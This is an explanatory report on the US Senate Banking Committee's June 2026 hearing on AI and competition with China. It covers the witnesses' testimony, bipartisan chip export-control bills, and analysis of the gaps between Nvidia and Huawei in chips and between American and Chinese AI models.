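# The Senate Banking Committee's June 2026 hearing on AI and competition with China

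## The committee, the witnesses and what was said on 11 June 2026

On 11 June 2026 the United States Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs held a public hearing on artificial intelligence (AI) titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina, chairs the committee. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is its ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. Senators and four witnesses discussed jobs, household bills and the borrowing that pays for the AI boom, but the main subject was competition with China, according to Quaggin's (2026) South China Morning Post report, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Senators of both parties feared that the United States could lose its lead, and much of the argument was about how much American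 technology Chinese companies should be able to buy.

A committee gathers evidence at a hearing but makes no decisions there. Each witness submits written testimony, speaks for five minutes and then takes questions from the senators who attend, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *US Senator Warren seeks Nvidia CEO testimony on China* (2026). The committee acts on bills at a separate meeting called a markup, where members propose amendments and vote on whether to send a bill to the full Senate. The chairman decides which bills the committee marks up and when. A bill he leaves off the agenda usually goes no further unless its sponsors attach it to a larger measure, such as the yearly defence bill.

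The Senate Banking Committee discusses computer chips because it is responsible for export controls, the rules that forbid selling a product or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. It therefore oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces those rules. One of the witnesses, Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, gave that oversight as his reason for adding an appendix on the economics of computing power to testimony that otherwise dealt with productivity and wages. The rest of the agenda comes from the committee's usual work on banks, credit and housing.

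### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of text, images or code. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, in small steps to improve its predictions. Training a model and using it to answer questions both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, much of which can be done at the same time. AI chips therefore have thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a few powerful ones.

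Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. Three of its products come up often in the debate on China. Blackwell is the most advanced generation at issue in the hearing, the H200 is older but still powerful, and the H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers.

"Compute" means the computing power available for training and running AI. How much a company has depends on the number and quality of its chips, which also need electricity, cooling and a building. Rinehart distinguishes training a model, which takes a large investment before the developer has anything to sell, from running it, which takes a continuing supply of compute because every question and answer uses chip time. He contrasts this with older software. Once Microsoft has written Word, another copy costs almost nothing, but another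 million chatbot users need more chips. Companies in a country short of chips can therefore train fewer large models and serve fewer customers with the models they have.

That is the reasoning behind controls on chips. A company that wants to export a restricted product applies to BIS for a licence, stating what it will ship and to whom, and BIS grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the product or the buyer. Chips above a certain level of performance need one for certain destinations, and the Entity List names foreign companies and institutions to which nobody may sell listed goods without one. Feith (2026), another of the witnesses, called the list one of the government's basic tools against Chinese buyers and the brokers and shell companies that act for them.

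A listed company can avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to prevent this with an Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. Feith told the committee that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. He added that BIS was on course to add fewer names to the list in 2026 than in any year for a decade.

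The United States first controlled AI chips as a class in October 2022. The rules covered chips above set levels of performance and the machines that make advanced chips. They reach chips from Taiwanese factories because American law extends to foreign goods whose makers rely on American technology. Nvidia responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. One was the H800, and Rinehart notes that Chinese developers learned to get more performance from it. The government tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia followed with the H20. President Trump's administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July and opened the way to H200 sales in December, but continued to rule out Blackwell.

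By June 2026 the argument was only partly about where to set such limits. Export law developed around physical goods that cross a border, and Feith's testimony largely lists ways around it. Smugglers can bring chips into China through third countries. Chinese companies can use the internet to rent chips that stay outside China. China can also buy chipmaking machines and produce its own chips. Each of the bills that senators discussed at the hearing addresses one of these routes or the direct sale of chips.

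### Who came, and who declined

Four people testified, according to the Senate Banking Committee's official notice of the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Mike Flynn represented the most direct commercial interest. He is senior vice president and counsel at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which lobbies for 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and AI laboratories. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Intel are members. Such companies' interests can conflict, since a sale to China that earns money for a chip designer may hurt an AI laboratory with Chinese rivals.

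Both could probably accept the recommendations in Flynn (2026). Flynn wanted more money and staff for BIS and supported a proposed budget increase of $215 million, or about 90%. He also wanted the government to promote American AI exports and agree on controls with allies. He opposed Congress writing technical limits into statute. He argued that chips change faster than laws, and that a company planning to spend billions on them needs to know which body makes the rules.

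David Feith argued for stricter controls. He is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and a former deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asia. Until 2025 he was senior director for technology and national security on President Trump's National Security Council. His background makes him hard to dismiss as a partisan critic, which gives some weight to his complaint that the administration's policy and enforcement had drifted. His testimony praises the administration's stated aim of keeping the most advanced chips from China, then describes how, in his view, it had failed to carry out that aim.

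Will Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets and takes no institutional positions. He asked Congress for better data and for planning for several possible futures, and proposed no new rules for AI. Sarah Myers West, who is on the other side of the debate over AI rules, leads the AI Now Institute with Amba Kak. Myers West (2026) describes it as a policy research institute founded in 2017. According to AI Now's (2026) summary of her testimony, she spoke about the danger that the AI industry poses to the wider economy, whether or not there is a bubble.

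No witness came from Nvidia or the administration, although Warren had sought witnesses from both. On 4 June she wrote to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, inviting him to explain the company's views on export controls and its business in China, but without a subpoena he was not obliged to attend. In a letter quoted in Domino Theory's *Jensen Huang Ducks Senate Hearing on AI*, Huang replied that he was "unable to attend" and offered Warren a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. Stan (2026) also reported the offer in *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales*.

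Warren responded on 8 June that the public deserved answers in a public forum (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify*, 2026). She protested again when Huang had a private dinner with Republican senators (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*). Huang testified before the committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

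Warren told the hearing that Huang had claimed that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China and that the Chinese military did not want them. She said federal prosecutors were alleging the unlawful diversion of chips and servers worth billions of dollars. Because Huang was absent, senators could only compare his claims with the prosecutors' allegations, and could not ask him what Nvidia knew about its customers.

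Also on 8 June, Warren wrote to Scott to ask for a further hearing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, she wanted Bessent to account for the debts of AI companies and for an executive order on AI that she considered too weak. She wanted Lutnick to explain a notice that BIS had posted on Sunday 31 May, which said that selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence even if the buyer is outside China. Warren called this quiet clarification a "major bombshell" because it suggested that Chinese companies might until then have been buying Nvidia's best chips abroad legally. Feith drew the same inference from the notice in his testimony.

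### The opening statements

Scott began by asking how to get artificial intelligence right, and spent most of his time on what AI might do for ordinary people. He gave examples from his own state: a family in North Charleston that saves time and money on a mortgage, a small business in Greenville that becomes more competitive, and an older person in Columbia whom AI protects from fraud. He said about a fifth of small businesses already used AI to cut costs, and he expected lower prices to follow. The text of his remarks, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026), shows little support for regulation. He said affordability would come from entrepreneurs and workers, not from "government bureaucracy", and that senators should ask whether any proposed rule would make it harder for a community bank to lend or a start-up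 to grow.

Scott said the country could not afford to let China gain a technological edge, and he warned that China and its technology company Huawei were trying to displace American products around the world. He was much less definite about how to prevent this. He named no bill, but said he wanted export controls that were "clear and concise", that let American companies compete abroad and that did not hand adversaries tools to use against the United States. Both Nvidia and supporters of tighter controls could agree with that description.

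Warren's angry statement began with three domestic complaints: data centres that push up household electricity bills, AI companies whose borrowing could endanger banks, and workers whose jobs might disappear before anyone had prepared for it. For those workers, she proposed a tax on AI to pay for free education, apprenticeships and new jobs. Turning to Nvidia, she said Huang wanted to sell advanced chips to China and the administration was relaxing rules that would have stopped him. She listed what she saw as the price of that access, including a $1 million donation from Nvidia to the president's inauguration and a donation from Huang towards the White House ballroom. If it was not bribery, she said, it smelled like it. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) gives her statement in full. The donations show access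 and a motive but do not establish that money changed the policy, and Warren offered no direct evidence that it had.

Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, argued for urgency more strongly than either of them. He told the hearing that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, because the country that led would set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power". Banks was also Warren's partner on one of the bills she was about to raise.

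### The exchange over three bills

Warren questioned Feith first. She asked how worried the country should be about advanced chips falling into the wrong hands, and he answered, "very worried". He cited the Chinese military and repression within China, but spent longer on a commercial argument. He said that chips America sells to China help Chinese companies build cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries. Those sales would therefore work against Washington's effort to spread American AI around the world.

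Warren then asked Feith about three bipartisan bills. She and Banks had introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which covers exports of advanced chips to China. She also supported the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, along with Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. She had joined Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, on the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling. When she asked whether Congress should pass all three, Feith said, "Yes, and kudos on the bipartisanship."

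Feith's answer matched his written testimony, which urged the Senate to pass these three bills and three more, on renting chips remotely, on copying the abilities of American AI models and on the equipment in factories that receive American subsidies. He described the six as interlocking, each addressing part of the problem. Warren did not ask Flynn the same question. He would have answered differently on at least one of the bills, the Chip Security Act, which he opposed because it would legally require companies to track the chips they export. He wrote that foreign customers already worried about Washington's control over American technology, and that the European Union was considering a proposal prompted by fears of an American "kill switch". He thought those fears were unfounded but expected a tracking mandate to increase them.

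After Feith's endorsement, Warren told Scott, the chairman, that the bills had broad support and that the committee should mark them up that month. Scott asked whether she yielded the rest of her time. "No," she said, to laughter, and moved on to the debts of AI companies. Scott, who set the committee's timetable, had neither agreed nor refused, so after the hearing the bills still had sponsors in both parties but no markup date.

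### What "safeguards" meant

IANS reported the next day that lawmakers of both parties had warned that America would lose its edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards around AI. Further down, the report describes the area of agreement more narrowly, as the need to limit China's access to advanced American AI technologies. Republicans and Democrats did not both want to regulate AI, although the first description could easily suggest that they did. The three bills fit the narrower description, since they all concern hardware, who may buy it and where it ends up. As Warren and Feith described them, none would require a developer to test a model before releasing it, or a bank to explain why an automated system had turned down a loan.

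The hearing showed a familiar division over such rules. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced AI systems for national-security risks. The examination could last up to a month before public release, according to Huamani (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*. In her letter to Scott, Warren objected that companies could ignore the process as soon as it became inconvenient, and she called for strict, mandatory standards. Flynn praised the order as constructive and favourable to innovation. He wanted Congress to give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that assesses advanced models, but this would support government testing rather than impose a duty on companies.

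Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, also a Democrat, spoke in different terms from Warren. She said that the United States should lead the world in AI, and that it could help businesses grow and strengthen national security, provided people could trust it. In remarks released by Senator Alsobrooks's office (2026), she said that families and workers must be able to rely on the systems they use when they apply for a loan or buy a home, and that AI "cannot just be happening around them or to them". Her remarks were closer to Scott's examples than to Warren's criticism, though Scott looked to business to deliver the benefits and asked first what a rule would cost.

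Feith gave Republicans a way to support export controls while favoring light regulation at home. He argued that light regulation has never meant selling strategic technology to adversaries, and that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. On this view, an export control is a security measure that leaves American companies free to build what they like for everyone else. This argument helps explain how senators who distrust regulation could back bills that restrict some of the country's most valuable companies.

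Several Republican senators, whom IANS does not name, disagreed, saying that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors. Flynn's testimony contains the fullest version of that argument. The American semiconductor industry made about three-quarters of its 2023 sales outside the United States, and that revenue pays for research and factories at home. If Washington forbids a sale that a foreign supplier is free to make, China gets the goods anyway and the American company loses the income.

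The argument depends on there being another supplier. Flynn's example is chipmaking equipment, which companies in allied countries sell to Chinese buyers, even to firms on the Entity List. He concludes that the allies should adopt controls too, which is also Feith's position and the purpose of the MATCH Act. Flynn gives no comparable example for finished AI chips. Feith denies that there is another supplier at the top of that market, because Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's and it cannot make nearly as many. So the two disagree less about whether to restrict China than about how soon Chinese or other suppliers could replace what America withholds, and about whether Congress or BIS should set the limits.

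The split over export controls was thus more within the Republican party than between the parties. Banks, Ricketts and Cotton had joined Democrats in sponsoring bills that went further than the administration. Two weeks after the hearing, Banks appeared at a Hudson Institute event with Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both called for a law to keep American AI chips from China, according to a report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026). Warren agreed with them on the remedy and blamed the problem on corruption. Feith made much the same complaints about policy as Warren but did not discuss motives.

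There was some common ground on measuring AI's effects. Rinehart wanted statistics that show how AI changes the work people do, and Flynn supported bills to study its effects on employment. On the day of the hearing, Warren and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act. It would direct the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that studies risks to the financial system, to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream*, 2026). The bill would require far less of AI companies than the mandatory oversight Warren wanted, but unlike the three chip bills, it initially had only Democratic support.

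## Whether computing power decides the AI race

Controls on chips are worthwhile only if chips do much to determine who leads in AI. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) argued that they do. He expected talent, capital, energy, data and compute to decide the competition, and he conceded that China was strong in many of these, with excellent engineers, plenty of electricity, capable AI companies and a government ready to put resources behind them. But China is short of compute, and Feith thought compute would probably matter most, because progress in the most advanced AI depends increasingly on scale. The United States and its allies also control most of the supply. He therefore called compute China's "principal chokepoint" and warned that the American lead would last only if policy preserved it.

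This argument is partly about what matters in AI and partly about what Washington can affect. The United States cannot take away China's engineers or power stations, but it can withhold chips, and that would be a reason to control them even if talent mattered just as much. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He wrote in December 2025 that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, which would leave hardware as the only American advantage. American cloud companies were also investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, but McGuire attributes this mainly to the Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips to fill such buildings.

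To explain the stakes, Feith first cited Israel's strikes on dozens of individual military and nuclear leaders on the first night of its 12-day war with Iran in 2025. He said such individualised targeting had never been possible before. He also cited the autonomous drones that Ukraine launched from deep inside Russia against strategic aircraft. He feared that Beijing would build and export a surveillance system that used AI to combine people's voice recordings, locations, purchases and medical records. He saw Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking might become, and he expected similar moments in biology.

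Feith did not say how much compute any of this requires, and some of his examples support his case better than others. Israel and Ukraine carried out their operations without being leaders in training large models. Surveillance of a whole population would need many chips, though perhaps not the best model. Mythos is the stronger example because its hacking ability came with general progress in the most advanced models. That progress has continued. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to beat a small test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest test network.

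### The gap in chips

Feith told the committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. His source was McGuire, who had compared the product plans both companies published in 2025. McGuire compared the chips by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. He found a gap of about five times in late 2025 and projected 17 times for the second half of 2027.

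The upper end of Feith's range probably reflects a newer Huawei chip. By McGuire's measure, the Ascend 950, Huawei's main product for 2026, is weaker than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, compares the 950 with Nvidia's B300, a top Blackwell chip. At the low precision often used to run models, the B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second, nearly seven times the 950's 2 quadrillion. The 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

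Huawei's 950 is weaker than the 910C, the chip it follows, which is unusual, and the likely reason supports Feith. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, reportedly made much of the silicon for the 910C, some of which Huawei had obtained through a shell company. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, whose process is less mature. Each of the 950's two processing dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, is about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

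The forecast of a 17-fold gap is less secure than it was in June. It assumed that the Ascend 950 would still be Huawei's best widely available chip when Nvidia was selling its next generation, Rubin, because Huawei had planned the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). One variant will also have twice the expected low-precision performance, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). Based on Epoch AI's figures, Rubin has roughly nine times the performance of the 960 as Huawei first described it. If the 960 arrives early in 2027, the gap for that year would be about half of what Feith told the senators, or less.

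These are still plans, and Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, accounted for the faster schedule and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

Output matters as well as quality, since a company could in principle make up for weak chips by producing more of them. Feith's output figures come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They count chips in B300-equivalents, the number of B300s that would do the same work. The institute expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Huawei's output would therefore be 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total, which Feith rounded to 1% to 2%.

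The range is wide because it combines two conflicting forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half from 2025, to 62,000, because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two-thirds, to 160,000. Neither figure includes other Chinese chip designers, which together made half as much as Huawei in 2025, according to an estimate the institute cites. Including them at the same proportion in 2026 would raise China's share to between 1.3% and 3.5%.

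A larger omission is that Chinese companies also use foreign chips, which they have imported legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. The institute assumed in its scenarios that American buyers would get three-quarters of the American companies' output and partner countries would get the rest. If China got none, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026. If smugglers diverted 4% of the American output, about 276,000 B300-equivalents, China would get more compute from smuggled chips than from its own factories, and the American advantage would fall to between 11 and 12 times. Those ratios cover only new chips, and the institute put the American lead in existing AI supercomputing capacity at only about five times.

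More recent estimates of Huawei's output are higher. Epoch AI's median estimate is 800,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. McGuire had used the 2025 figure as a deliberately extreme assumption, twice the highest public estimate he could find. If Epoch AI is right, outside analysts had underestimated Huawei. But Nvidia's output also grew, to an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026. Because Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power remained small.

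| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Compared with | Huawei's output as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | All American companies | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| McGuire, December 2025, main case | 1 million chips | Nvidia | Under 3% |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 2 million chips | Nvidia | About 4% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Nvidia | Under 4%, at most 6% |

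White House officials reportedly took a much more generous view of Huawei when they decided to allow H200 sales. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted press reports that the officials expected Huawei to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 and had concluded that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The two systems may perform equally well, but Huawei's contains 384 chips and Nvidia's 72. Linking more chips together helps a company compensate for weak chips, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best, but it also uses up Huawei's scarce supply of chips faster.

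The scarcest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips for the year depend on that stockpile or on smuggled memory, and half use a slower kind of memory that suits only some tasks. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even under optimistic assumptions about China's memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

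Feith was right about the hardware, and the revisions since June do not change that conclusion much. His figures show that Huawei cannot soon replace Nvidia, but they do not measure how much computing power Chinese companies have.

### The gap in models

Chinese models are closer to the best American ones than they should be if computing power decides the race. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a set of standard tests and put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model like Kimi and run it, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a longer lag for hacking, of six to seven months. American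 laboratories also have unreleased models, so the gap between the best on each side may be wider than either figure.

McGuire gives a way to convert between a ratio of chips and a lag in months. The compute used to train a leading model has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a laboratory with a fifth of its rival's compute could match a given training run about 13 months later, and one with a twenty-fifth would need about 27 months. A three-month lag corresponds to a rival having only 1.4 times as much compute, and a lag of six to seven months to a rival having about twice as much. The calculation is rough and treats compute as the only thing that improves a model, but it shows that Chinese laboratories are doing much better than one would expect from the hardware figures.

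One reason is that Chinese developers have mostly not trained their models on Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress wrote in 2025 that they overwhelmingly used American ones. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Epoch AI recounts that it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand. It went back to Nvidia. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models in July 2026.

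National totals are also a poor guide to what one company can do. A training run needs many chips in one place for weeks or months, and a country with few chips can still assemble enough for a handful of runs. Much of America's computing power goes to serving customers or running experiments, some of which fail. A company that follows the leaders can skip some of those failures because it already knows which methods worked. It can also train its own model on answers from the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. Chinese researchers have also been inventive with the computing power they have. The Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls, accepted that DeepSeek had matched its American competitors in efficiency.

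The tests Raschka used also measure the quality of a model's answers, so they miss other ways a chip shortage can harm a company. It may have to limit how many customers it serves, how long a model works on each problem or how many AI agents it runs at once. Feith noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. A company is unlikely to invent a shortage, because admitting to one could put off customers, although executives might exaggerate it to win help from Beijing.

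This evidence weakens Feith's claim that compute is likely to be the decisive factor, at least if the race is to have the best model. The American advantage in chips has produced a lead of months in model quality. It may make a bigger difference to how many people and businesses can use AI, though that is harder to measure. A lead of a few months can still be valuable in cyber security, because defenders can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable tools. But if the lag that Epoch AI measured applies to Mythos, open-weight models would reach its April level of hacking ability by about the end of 2026.

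Chip scarcity may also help explain why China's best-known models are open-weight. In the appendix to his testimony, Rinehart writes that every large AI company faces a choice between owning its computing infrastructure and renting it. The strongest American companies do both to secure enormous capacity, then sell access to closed models that run on it. Chinese companies without the best chips cannot easily copy that business. Rinehart argues that they therefore have good reason to compete on efficiency, useful applications and how widely their models spread. Releasing a model's parameters helps it spread and lets users run it on their own hardware, so the developer does not have to supply the computing power for every query.

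This account of the incentives is plausible, but Rinehart offers no data showing that it was the main motive. Companies with plenty of chips also publish open-weight models. Raschka calculates that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon is among the world's largest owners of AI chips, so compute can hardly explain Kimi's lead over Ergo. American companies with the most advanced models usually prefer to sell access to them, while several Chinese rivals publish their best models.

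### Whether controls make China self-reliant

The most common objection to Feith's policy is that it gives China a reason to build what America refuses to sell. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips will push it to develop its own chips more effectively, and that American leadership will suffer in the end. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Kumar, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois, similarly argues that the controls have only driven China to build its own AI industry.

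Feith replied that China did not need the encouragement. It had come to dominate or become self-sufficient in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric cars, ships, drones and telecoms equipment, though the United States had never imposed comparable controls on them. Beijing's drive for self-reliance began long before the recent rules on chips. In AI chips, where the controls are strict, Chinese companies are struggling because they lack tools, knowledge and scale. He said relaxing the rules "would subsidize" China's effort, not stop it.

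His list of industries shows that China can become self-reliant without American controls. His critics claim that controls affect the pace, and the list does not rule that out. Huawei itself is a good example for them. The first Trump administration cut the company off from American technology in 2019, and CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation effort to escape dependence on Western semiconductors. In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with an advanced processor made by SMIC. A second commentary from Brookings treats the phone as proof that Huawei had recovered from the ban.

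But phone processors are easier to make than AI chips because their dies are smaller. Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of the dies for a Huawei phone processor, each 137 square millimetres, were usable, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be usable at the same defect rate. The largest AI chips use dies of about that size. Huawei can therefore make competitive phones with a process that still leaves it short of AI chips.

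The better argument against Feith is that the controls pushed Chinese customers towards Chinese chips and software. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, few had reason to struggle with Huawei's less mature programming tools. A company planning a data centre also needs to know it can buy the same hardware in five years, and American rules have changed several times since 2022. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the controls convinced Chinese companies and officials that they had to become self-sufficient, and that companies which once preferred American chips now design products for Chinese ones. By July 2026 Chinese suppliers had more than half of their home market, as Li reported. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributed Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

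Epoch AI, whose estimates otherwise support Feith's argument, accepts that this could matter. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it and Nvidia kept fixing them. Export controls now lead Chinese laboratories to do more of this demanding work on Huawei's chips. These laboratories are short of compute, so they have a strong incentive to get the most from each chip, and many publish their methods, which makes it easier for Huawei to learn from them. Epoch AI calls the process nascent and says that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. If the process develops further, Huawei's chips could become more useful even without improvements to the hardware.

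The two sides often measure different things. Critics point to Huawei's growth, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's output nearly doubled in a year. Feith compares Huawei with Nvidia, which is also growing and makes much better chips. Both observations are correct, but they don't show how fast Huawei would have grown if Nvidia had been free to sell in China, which no one can observe directly.

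Export controls can cover finished chips or the machines and memory needed to make them. A ban on selling finished chips removes Huawei's strongest competitor and so gives it customers, while controls on machines and memory limit how many of those customers it can supply. For this reason, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that Washington was hastening China's rise with broad chip bans but should keep working with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Institute for Progress wants both kinds of control. It argues that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so losing some customers to Nvidia would hardly slow it down.

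Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a commercial interest in the outcome, and his view is closer to the critics'. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes the controls, reports that he considers them futile because China can use its other advantages to assemble large amounts of computing power. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) put his position more carefully to the Senate in December. He said America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, but also that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Feith had rejected market share in China as a measure of success because he expected chips sold there to strengthen American companies' rivals elsewhere.

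Beijing also influences how much Nvidia sells. In 2025 Chinese regulators barred companies from buying some of Nvidia's weaker chips, officially to promote domestic ones. The Institute for Progress and McGuire both suspected the ban was a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. Feith told the committee that as of April 2026 China had received none of the H200s that Washington had approved in December, and he thought resistance in Beijing might be part of the reason. If Chinese officials plan to reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington decides, allowing more American sales will do little to slow Huawei.

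## Chip sales to China and to Chinese companies abroad

By June 2026 the administration's stated policy allowed Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips with a licence but barred them from buying Blackwells. In practice, the approved H200s were slow to arrive, while foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had apparently been able to buy Blackwells for about a year.

### What Washington allowed and what China received

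The Trump administration first reversed itself on the H20 chip, blocking sales to China in April 2025 and allowing them in July. The chip was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which Feith told the committee made it useful for running AI on a large scale. A chip running a model has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer, so slow memory can limit its speed more than slow arithmetic does.

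The H200, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow into China, was a much larger concession than the H20. Its total processing performance, the measure used in export rules, is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The chips travel from factories in Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them before they go on to China (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House said the same terms would apply to chips from AMD and Intel. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the tariff when the chips enter the country.

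In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to sell H200s to China case by case, subject to security conditions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes this as an easing of policy, whereas Feith called the rules relatively restrictive. Both descriptions are fair, since BIS had previously refused such applications almost automatically. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Feith said none of the chips had reached China by April, and *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments only in late August. Even then, Nvidia forecast no revenue from data-centre chips in China. At the time of the hearing, China had probably received few H200s legally, if any.

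Sales then rose quickly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If each chip cost between $25,000 and $30,000, a plausible price for an H200, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them. Reuters' sources said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

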